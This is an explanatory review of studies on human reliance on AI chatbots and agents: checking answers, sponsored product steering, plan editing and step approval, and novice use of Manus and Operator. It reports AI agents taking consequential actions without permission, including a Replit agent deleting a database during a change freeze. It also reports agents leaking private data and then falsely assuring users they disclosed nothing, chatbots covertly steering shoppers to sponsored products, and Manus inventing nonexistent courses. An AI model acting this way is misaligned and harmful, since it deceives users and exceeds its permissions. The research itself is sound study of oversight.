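People who use a chatbot in everyday life can also easily use a search engine, and Yazan and colleagues designed their experiment to reflect this. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, which could search the web and supplied working links. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened a Google search for the question, and participants could use any other site. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

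Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from links the chatbot had supplied, so a study that counted only clicks on those links would miss nearly all of this checking.

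Checking didn't reliably make people more accurate, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, while people who consulted another AI tool were. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. Yazan and colleagues picked subjects on which web sources conflict, and used the most common misleading result as the chatbot's wrong answer, so an ordinary search would often have turned up the same mistake. Checking a product claim may work better when the manufacturer publishes the relevant figure, and just as badly when the only sources are reviews copied from one another.

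Roughly half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot. It began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further, but its facts were the same. When the answer was wrong, warmth about doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked the answer.

The warmth result is fairly fragile. The effect on agreement wasn't statistically significant across right and wrong answers combined, and people with the warm chatbot weren't significantly less accurate. On the other hand, the neutral chatbot scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a slightly friendlier one. The researchers also removed people who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes. They had good reasons, but this may have excluded some of the most reliant participants.

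### How people question answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations also fit the idea that some people or situations involve much more checking than others. After questioning one answer, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the chatbot in their next reply. Most of that gap came from differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, estimates ranged from about 3 points less likely to about 8 points more likely, depending on the method.

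The wording of an answer mattered little by comparison. Users' chance of checking an answer, relative to their chance of accepting it, was 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty and 23% higher when it suggested checking. Answers that invoked research or experts were hardly more likely than others to contain a link, so shoppers can't take "experts recommend" as a sign that an answer includes one.

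These records also leave out the people who matter most to a study of first answers. Biswas and Lin could label an answer only if the user replied to it, so their figures exclude any shopper who reads a recommendation, closes the chat and buys the product. In the SUV experiment, 30 of 51 people stopped after one question. Conversation records don't show what people went on to buy, either.

### Steering shoppers toward sponsored products

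The wrong answers in these experiments didn't benefit anyone, but a company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer some recommendations over others. Two large ones now show ads beside or within AI answers. Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. The study also describes an earlier test of 23 models, in which most recommended a sponsored flight when the instructions gently favored it, although it cost about twice as much.

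*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the strongest experiment on whether shoppers notice such persuasion. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books on offer to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

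| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot had little effect by itself on how often people picked sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that rate by 34.4 percentage points, with no significant differences between the five models.

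Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. The chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and it often attached caveats to the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot gave more caveats about its rivals and described them more flatly, and this link was stronger than the one with extra praise. It is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. If it proves causal, shoppers who watch for a sales pitch could miss the more effective tactic of playing down the rival products.

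Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most who had wanted the book still did. The software picked sponsored books at random from the search results, so choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

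Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, removed that ambiguity by having participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as effective when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in the outcome. This fits the definition of overreliance and suggests that the book readers' contentment would offer little reassurance to someone choosing a pension.

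The evidence on labels is weak. In the book experiment, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one. Labels might do some good, but they clearly didn't bring sponsored choices back down to the 22.4% or 26.8% seen without persuasion.

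People also miss ad labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested ads inside chatbot answers. Of the participants who received an ad disclosure, 29 neither noticed nor clicked it, 27 noticed it and 4 clicked it. The researchers had modeled the disclosure on the label Google puts on sponsored search results.

A blunter warning may work better than a "Sponsored" tag, because it describes the purpose of the conversation and not just a product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining how the chatbot would try to persuade them, and a banner then reminded them that it was "instructed to change your opinion". But the experiment concerned opinions, and someone buying a book may be less inclined to argue.

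The steering results all depend on the instructions given to the model, not on how often it makes factual errors, so better accuracy alone won't make them obsolete. Salvi and colleagues told the models to promote certain books. Their study shows that a shop could steer customers this way, but not how many shops do.

Shoppers have at least one simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short prompts that a user could add to a request. The most effective prompt, which asked for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two from OpenAI. Because so few people notice the steering, a shopper would have to ask for a table every time, even when nothing seems wrong.

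## Editing plans and approving steps: an experiment with 248 people

An agent that books and pays can help its user catch mistakes by showing its plan before it starts and by asking for approval before each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both with 248 people. The researchers expected each kind of involvement to help people judge when to trust the agent and get more tasks done correctly. Neither did so reliably, and participants trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

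### How the agent worked

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, from the same generation of OpenAI models as the tool in the SUV experiment. For each request, it first wrote a numbered plan. A main step might be "3. Book repair service", and the lines under it, numbered 3.1 or 3.1.3, gave details like the appointment time. The agent then turned each main step into one action, a call to a software function with the details filled in. It carried out the action in a simulation, so no bank or repair company received anything.

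The agent could take only one action per main step, a rule the researchers explained in a tutorial. If a step described two actions, the agent would probably leave one out.

People who could edit the plan were able to rewrite, add or delete a step, or split one main step into two. A button showed them the actions available to the agent. Once the agent had started, they couldn't change the plan.

People who approved steps saw each proposed action on a card. They could approve it, give feedback to get a new proposal, or override it by choosing an action and filling in the details themselves. If they disliked the result, they could give feedback and have the agent try again.

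### The groups and the tasks

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and divided them into four groups. In one group, 63 people neither edited nor approved anything. Another 64 approved steps, 61 edited plans, and 60 did both. Everyone did the same six tasks in random order.

| Task | Perceived risk | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | High | Flawed: puts both trades in one main step |
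| Check a credit card debt, pay $12,000 toward it, check upcoming bills | High | Flawed: omits looking up the full card number |
| Book a TV repair | High | Flawed: ends with a step that matches no available action |
| Set weekday alarms and change Thursday's | Low | Sound |
| Book a return flight from London to Amsterdam | Low | Sound |
| Plan a week in Japan and find hotels | Low | Sound |

In a pilot, nine people rated the risk of ten candidate tasks. The researchers then picked three from the riskier half and three from the safer half. All three riskier tasks had flawed plans and all three safer ones had sound plans, so the experiment can't show whether people judge plans better or worse when more is at stake.

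### What the researchers measured

**Plan quality** runs from 1 to 5. A plan scores 1 if it doesn't cover the request, 2 if it covers the request but breaks a formatting rule (for example, by putting two actions in one main step), 3 if a step calls for the wrong action, 4 if a detail is missing or wrong, and 5 if it is complete. The researchers rated the edited plans themselves.

**Execution accuracy** is the share of tasks that ended with the right result. Harmless extra actions, such as another flight search, don't count against it. A stricter measure requires the exact sequence of actions the researchers set as correct.

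**Calibrated trust** measures whether a participant's yes-or-no answer about trust matched one of these scores. Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. They were calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. The researchers asked a similar question about the execution and compared the answer with whether the result was right.

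### Booking one TV repair in four ways

In the repair task, the user wanted a Sony television fixed at 6 p.m. the next day, and the reservation number. The agent's four-step plan was to get the user's contact details, find a repair service, book it, and notify the user. The first three steps were fine, but the agent had no action for notifying anyone. It still tried to turn step 4 into an action, and in the run shown in the paper's appendix, it sent the repair request a second time.

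People with no involvement couldn't prevent this. The agent's behavior varied from run to run, and the result was right for 44% of them.

For people who approved steps, the second request would appear on a card before the agent sent it. Someone who remembered approving the same request a moment earlier could stop it, but only by giving feedback or substituting something harmless, because the card had no button for skipping a step. The result was right in 42% of these runs. Only 12% matched the exact sequence, compared with 44% when people had no involvement. Many people evidently changed or added something without improving the outcome.

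People who edited the plan could delete step 4 before the agent began, the correction the researchers intended, but they could also make the plan worse. Deleting line 3.1, for example, would remove the lines beneath it, which held the TV's model, the appointment time and the booking itself. Splitting step 3 in two would make the agent look for an extra action and perhaps send another duplicate request. The edited plans averaged 2.7 for quality, down from 3.0, and the result was right for 36% of this group.

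People who both edited the plan and approved steps could delete step 4 or, if they missed it, catch the second request. They got the right result 52% of the time. None of these differences in execution accuracy was statistically significant.

### None of the four hypotheses held

The researchers predicted that editing would improve calibrated trust in the plan and task performance, and that approving steps would improve calibrated trust in the execution and task performance. The results supported none of the four predictions. Execution accuracy came out as follows:

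| Task | No involvement | Approved steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency exchange, where a user had to split a step so that the agent would make both trades, but few people did this. Editing significantly lowered plan quality on four of the other five tasks, and it made the alarms go wrong more often. The drop in quality is partly a result of the design, since three of the plans already had the top rating and editing could not improve them. On the alarm task, people who edited were also significantly worse calibrated about the plan than those who didn't.

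Approving steps helped significantly only with the Japan trip. The plan said to ask the user to choose among several routes, but the agent chose one itself, usually the wrong one. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving steps raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, so most of those asked to approve steps still got a wrong result.

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites their study when it recommends automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. For the highest-risk uses, it also recommends that an expert approve the plan first. In the experiment, the group with automatic planning and user-involved execution got 53% of tasks right, compared with 54% for people who did nothing. Given how much participants'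 scores varied, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 6. The experiment therefore gives the recommendation little support, though there are other good reasons to ask before an agent makes a payment.

People who both edited plans and approved steps had the best average, 56%. The paper also reports 58% for this group, after leaving out the tasks on which editing had lowered plan quality. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of approving steps, but in a real product, users who can edit plans will sometimes make them worse.

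Most participants intervened when they could. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who approved steps, 114 changed an action in at least one task. They overrode the agent with their own action 445 times. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and approving steps took more effort. Both left people less confident in the stage they had worked on.

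### Misplaced trust in plausible plans

The results show that users trusted agents too much when the agents' plans seemed plausible. The paper's abstract says that users "can easily mistrust" such agents, but in ordinary English that would mean users were too suspicious.

In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone saw the same plans, so the calibration scores show what share of people trusted each one. That share ranged from 79% to 97% for the flawed plans and from 81% to 97% for the sound ones, with an average of 87% for both. The four groups scored 50% or 51% on calibrated trust. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 50%, because half of the plans were sound.

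How much harm this trust would do depends on what the agent did with the plan. For people with no involvement, the figures were:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Japan trip | Sound | 81% | 6% |

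The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent usually got the right result anyway. According to the appendix, the agent couldn't do the task correctly without the missing lookup, which is hard to reconcile with the 78%. The people who trusted this plan were mostly right about the outcome, yet the paper counts them as miscalibrated. It counts the 81% who trusted the Japan trip plan as calibrated, although the agent nearly always failed at that task. A user deciding whether to let the agent proceed cares about the result. By that standard, the worst misjudgments were about the currency exchange and the Japan trip, and reading the plan more carefully would have helped with only one of them.

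People became more skeptical once the agent had run. On the currency exchange, 89% of those with no involvement had trusted the plan, but 52% trusted the execution. Among those who approved each step, 56% trusted the execution. The agent had missed one of the two trades every time, so about half of the participants were still wrong to trust the execution after it had finished.

Calibration also didn't improve with experience. People who had used automatic assistants more, or who were more inclined to trust machines in general, were slightly worse at judging the execution. In the experiment that Lee and See cite, by contrast, more trusting people caught more failures. The correlations in the 248-person experiment are weak (about -0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1), so neither result can safely be used to predict who will be careful.

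He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking convincing. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice". This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment had no badly presented plans for comparison.

The flaws were also hard to see because all three concerned how the plan fitted the software. The currency plan listed both trades, and a reader could find the problem only by remembering the rule about one action per main step. A bank clerk who knew a lot about currency could have approved that plan. "Notify the user" seems a sensible end to a repair booking unless the reader has checked the list of available actions. Participants may have judged the content of the plans fairly well but failed to predict what this particular agent would do with them.

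Other evidence also suggests that visible reasoning persuades people, as the explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *CogInstrument* (2026) tested a planning tool that drew the model's reasoning as a diagram of linked constraints. Participants' median trust in how the system represented its reasoning was 5.5, compared with 2.5 for a tool without the diagram. The diagram might have earned that trust by helping people find misunderstandings, as several said it did, but trust ratings can't establish this.

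### What carries over to current agents

The failure rates don't apply to current agents, which are far more capable. Even with a top-rated plan, the agent in the experiment got about a third of the tasks wrong, almost always because it filled in a detail incorrectly or couldn't produce a valid action. Current agents can also take several actions to complete one step, so the currency exchange would no longer fail for the same reason.

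The gap between a good plan and a good result probably carries over to today's agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' reports of agents failing at delegated tasks. In 11.5% of the reports, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. In 1.8%, the plan itself was the problem. The true difference could be smaller, because people can report only the failures they notice and may miss a bad plan that looks good. Still, a user who approves a plan can't assume that the agent will follow it.

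Similar controls are still in use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers ask users to approve a proposed action or change its details before it runs. Participants in the experiment had nearly the same choices on each card.

It is harder to say how people would behave outside the experiment. Participants earned £8.10 an hour plus a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, up to a total of 60 pence. The $12,000 credit card payment did not use real money, and people would probably check it more carefully if it came from their own account. But participants had just completed a tutorial on working with the agent, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, whereas someone setting an alarm at home may barely glance at the screen.

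The tasks also belonged to imaginary users, so participants could check the Japan itinerary against the written request but not against their own preferences. Real users know what they like, which could make both plans and proposed actions easier for them to judge. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so the results may slightly understate the harm that editing can do.

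### Later experiments on plans and oversight

If people accept plausible plans too readily, a designer could make them stop and think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. GPT-4o prepared a plan and a draft for each task. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and the matching drafts repeated the errors.

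Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed. Others had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People judged the flawed work less accurately than the sound work, which fits the earlier experiment. The assumptions exercise led to the least overreliance, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if exercise, not with clicking "Proceed". The evidence that it reduces overreliance is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

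A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses the accuracy ranking of the four groups, yet the paper calls the two rankings consistent. The analysis may have mistakenly counted errors instead of correct answers, in which case adjusted accuracy would be higher for the assumptions exercise than for "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work. Only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. Concentrating on the draft is a sensible way to review an essay that nobody has sent yet, but a user who waited to check the result of a payment would be too late to stop it.

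An experiment on live websites is more favorable to planning. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants. The strategies based on plans reduced agents' problematic actions more than they improved people's success at stopping the ones that did appear.

This partly contradicts *Plan-Then-Execute*, where editing made the average plan slightly worse. Plans may be more useful when they show that the agent has misunderstood the request, which a user can recognize without knowing how the software works. The two experiments agree more about execution. Chen and colleagues found that whether users intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it needed their judgment. The second TV repair request did need the user's judgment, but it appeared on the same kind of card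 as every harmless action.

Another way to involve users early is to have them write general rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. In an analysis of 94 participants, people who wrote rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than people who approved actions as they came up. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, and the plausible range for the difference is 10 to 40 points. Rules are also harder to get right than plans, because the writer has to anticipate actions that a plan would list.

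Asking for approval less often than at every step may work better. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) chose when an agent should pause by modeling how long errors take to find and repair. In a simulation, 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes taken from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item in a shopping cart. Compared with checking everything at the end, the pauses cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Catching a mistake early leaves less work to redo. The study measured how quickly people repaired mistakes, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that approving every step failed to raise accuracy.

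Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* also couldn't return to the plan after seeing it go wrong. One wanted to "plan, test, observe, back to planning". Someone who noticed that the agent had made only one of two currency trades couldn't add a step for the other. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that lets users edit a plan directly or by sending a message, but they still have to accept it before the agent starts. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a tool for scientists that alternates between planning and execution in a shared document.

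*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that goes further by showing the plan as a diagram in which a user can run a single step, inspect the result and revise the rest. With such a tool, a user could run the first currency trade, see that the other was missing and add it. The 13 people who tried it all worked at an industry research lab and used language models at least daily, so their experience is a poor guide to how a newcomer would manage.

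## First-time users of two commercial agents

The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* supervised a simulated agent on tasks for imaginary users. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try real products on topics they had picked themselves. The products were Manus, a general-purpose agent that controls its own computer, and OpenAI's Operator. Participants mostly got their tasks done and liked both agents. But some didn't want to give an agent a password, and many of those who ran into errors couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

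### What 102 products promised

Before the user study, Shome and colleagues collected 102 products that companies advertised as AI agents. They left out tools for specialists, such as programmers, because they wanted to know what companies were offering ordinary people. They sorted the advertised abilities into three categories: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (producing things like emails, websites and slides) and insight (finding information, analyzing it and making recommendations). The six most common abilities were:

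| Advertised ability | Category | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Insight | 98 |
| Recommendations | Insight | 44 |
| Automating tasks | Orchestration | 36 |
| Analyzing data | Insight | 31 |
| Writing | Creation | 25 |
| Operating interfaces or carrying out commands | Orchestration | 18 |

A product could have several abilities, so the two orchestration rows, which add up to 54, may count some products twice. That means at least 48 of the 102 "agents" were not advertised as operating other software. The list includes Netflix's recommendations and Spotify's AI DJ. Someone who knows the word "agent" from products like these has little reason to expect an agent to ask them to sign in to their Google account.

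The review covers only what companies promised, so the researchers set one task from each category to see what people could do with such products.

### Two tasks in an hour

Each participant joined an hour-long Zoom call, shared their screen and thought aloud while working on two tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on education, health or career. The interviewer assigned tasks and agents at random, aiming for roughly equal numbers. The holiday task required only an itinerary, so nobody had to let an agent pay for a flight.

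None of the participants had used an agent before, but 20 of the 31 used generative AI daily or almost daily.

The two agents had similar abilities but very different interfaces. Manus showed a chat beside a live view of its computer and logged every action it took. Users could send it new instructions while it was working. Operator showed a pulsing circle while it worked, with a small preview of its browser when it was using one, and then showed its whole reply at once. Both had a "Take Over" button that let the user control the agent's computer.

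Participants did best at planning holidays and worst at budgeting. Shome and colleagues say that people generally completed their tasks "with a reasonable degree of success", but they don't report completion rates. They measured ease of use with the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. On slides, Manus averaged 90.6 ("best imaginable") and Operator averaged 69.2 ("okay"). The other four combinations of task and agent scored between 70 and 90. Each average comes from 9 to 13 people, so only the large gap on slides deserves much attention.

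Work could score highly without being finished. People admired the slides Manus made, but almost none were ready to present them, because the slides had too much text or poor pictures. Manus users also often wanted links in their itineraries and budgets, because without them they would have to find each hotel or course again before booking it.

Many people found Operator slow and said they could search the web faster themselves. How an agent compares with browsing unaided depends on the user. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026), a case study of one technology expert with low vision, suggests that an agent can reduce the effort of navigating the web, though the user had limited control over it.

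### Operator's request to take over

The researchers describe five barriers to using the agents. One was that the agents often didn't behave as people expected. When people asked Operator for slides, it repeatedly asked them to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. It needed only the login to continue, but participants thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One woman complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

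The request makes sense if you know that Operator had no slide-making tool and had to use a website, but participants expected the slides to appear inside Operator.

Users could also expect too little of an agent. One man thought he would have to give Manus material for his slides and was pleased when it did the research itself.

People were nervous about making a request because they didn't know what an agent would do with it. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". Some people sent only the first step of a task, intending to continue later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote a long first prompt because they thought it had to be perfect.

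### Asking for a password before earning trust

Operator's request for a Google login also illustrates a second barrier, which is that users had to trust the agents before the agents had shown they were competent or secure. Operator asked for the login before the user had seen a single slide. One man said, "I don't particularly want to give it my Google account information". Sharing the login could also have exposed years of email, a much greater risk than a bad presentation.

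The study can't show how common such reluctance is, because the researchers don't say how many people objected. A careful person might also have refused to sign in because of the setting alone. The interviewer recorded the screen and asked participants not to share personal information, and the agents ran on accounts the researchers supplied.

People outside this study express similar worries. Many of the agent users Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China worried about their accounts and passwords. One thought an agent could easily extract them during a login. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 American adults. 68% said they used an agent at least weekly for a personal task, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. The survey came from SEON, which sells fraud-prevention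 software and benefits from such worries.

Other people do share access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. In October 2026, Bank of America told customers to stop giving agents their banking passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*). *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes several banks that are restricting agents' access.

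Users have good reason to be careful about letting agents sign in as them. *AgentTell* (2026) tested signed-in browser agents that read a user's private information on one website before doing a task on another. The user had told them not to reveal that information, and the task didn't require it. Agents that had read the user's affiliation still gave it away in 90.3% of sessions by choosing the route that matched it. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so a user who relied on that message would have no reason to look for the leak.

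### Questions that the agents didn't ask

Users also trusted an agent less when it went ahead without finding out what they wanted. One man over 65 noticed that the agent planning his trip had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool or the plaza. This did little harm because he was only reading an itinerary. If the agent had booked the room, he might not have learned about the bed until check-in.

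Users often don't realize that their prompt is missing such details. As one participant said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The choice of flights was especially hard to put into words because it could depend on frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times all at once, so many people wanted to pick their own flights.

Asking users more questions would help, but it may not be enough. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a shopping benchmark. All five did well when they received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but worse when they had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 57.0% when clarifying questions could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when they could not. For example, a traveler may not know whether the pool view matters until they see its price. Newer models may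 do better.

### Changing course once the agent had started

A third barrier was that the agents mostly worked in one way, finishing the whole job alone. That suited some people, but others wanted to help design every slide, and one woman preferred to do the groundwork herself and use AI to check that she hadn't missed anything.

Working alone also led the agents to make assumptions about their users. One man asked for a presentation about bats and got a series of pictures with very little text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," he said. An experienced traveler had the opposite problem and received basic tips about currency and smiling in public.

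Small corrections could be difficult. One man asked for a block of text to be removed from a slide and felt that this took longer than making the other seven slides. Several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to have the agent revise its work. Participants also asked for pause and stop buttons. Manus already accepted new instructions while it was working, but some people missed the message about this, and others worried that interrupting it would make it lose its progress.

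### Logs that people couldn't follow

A fourth problem was too much communication in Manus's log. One woman couldn't tell whether the phrases "scrolling down" and "clicking element" were jargon or signs that something was wrong. Another participant called the log "non-stop spewing".

Some users ignored the log because they cared only about the result, while others enjoyed watching the agent reason. Even those who wanted to follow along had trouble, because the important steps looked the same as the rest of the text, which moved too quickly to read. A short list of milestones, with the full log a click away, would probably have suited more users than either product's screen did.

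Even readable steps would not help everyone supervise the work. Both agents sometimes made slides by writing code, which surprised people who had expected ordinary presentation software. One man who saw the code became less confident that he would get what he wanted, and he had no easy way to check whether his worry was justified.

### Agents that got stuck without noticing

The last barrier was that the agents often failed to recognize their own limits. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator frequently got stuck on slide-making websites, perhaps because those sites block automated visitors. It usually froze without an error message.

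Many users didn't realize anything had failed. Some blamed the website or their computer's security settings, and one man blamed his own ignorance. They rewrote their prompts several times, assuming Operator had misunderstood them, until the interviewer stepped in. Someone at home would have no interviewer to help and might conclude that they were bad at writing prompts.

Manus could also make up an answer when it didn't have one. While helping one man budget his $2,000, it suggested courses that didn't exist. He noticed, and said he would have preferred "I don't know" or a link to somewhere he could look. A user who didn't notice might have planned their spending around the courses.

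### Impressed, but not ready to hand over control

The same person could be both enthusiastic and wary. One man said making slides like the ones Manus made would have taken him days or weeks. But he also said, "I still don't trust it completely." He wanted a pause button, doubted a car rental at $10 a day, and said he would plan a trip by hand first and compare the results.

These views are compatible, because he could reject a set of slides without losing money, but perhaps not a trip that the agent had already paid for. The usability survey measures something closer to the praise, since it includes a question about whether people felt confident using the product but none about whether they would give it a password.

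Some of this distrust looks like good judgment, though Shome and colleagues treat it as a barrier to using agents. The man relied on the agent for a draft but not for a whole trip, which Lee and See would call specific trust. Nearly half of the participants ran into errors, so this was a reasonable way to use the products of 2025. Designers who persuaded such users to trust the agents more, without making the agents more reliable, would be encouraging overreliance.

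### How far the results apply

The sample consisted of 23 men and 8 women, and 25 of the 31 had at least a bachelor's degree. Most also used chatbots regularly, so people with less experience would probably struggle more.

The participants' success is also hard to generalize. The researchers chose simple tasks they had checked were doable, and the interviewer sometimes helped when Operator broke down. Both probably made the agents look better than they would on a harder task at home. The researchers also acknowledge that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

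Nobody did the tasks by hand for comparison, so the study can't show whether the agents saved time or produced better results. The man who thought his slides would have taken days or weeks may have been right about the slides he got, but he might have made a plainer set, good enough for his talk, in an afternoon.

### What better models have changed

OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and no one seems to have repeated the study with newer agents. The best evidence of change comes from *Babysitting AI Agents*, which analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. Over that period, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of user-reported failures. The share of failures such as running on without progress or wasting money rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month.

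Better models have probably reduced the first kind of failure. The rise in the second kind is harder to interpret because these are shares of all reports, so a fall in one share raises the others. The researchers suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people began to delegate larger tasks, which gave agents more chances to get stuck.

Agents still have trouble recognizing their limits. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in the summer of 2026, each of whom rated a few types of failure. Of the 17 who rated agents continuing without making progress, 11 had experienced it, and of the 17 who rated overconfidence, 13 had experienced that. Agents can also underestimate what they can do. One Reddit user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail.

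Agents also still act without asking. Among the 6,623 failures in the Reddit posts, 276 involved an agent taking a consequential action without permission, and 81 involved an agent asking when it should have continued. People are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so these counts don't establish that agents ask too rarely overall. The posts also came largely from people who use agents for programming, so they provide little evidence about how well a beginner would do using an agent to plan a holiday.

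Some of the barriers depend more on the product than on the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. All 12 occurred both when users were involved in each step and when agents worked mostly alone. What users could see, stop or undo depended partly on how a company had set up the agent. Public reports favor dramatic failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common each type is. But they suggest that a more capable model won't by itself provide the pause button that the participants in 2025 wanted. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterward.

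## A shopping assistant that fills the cart

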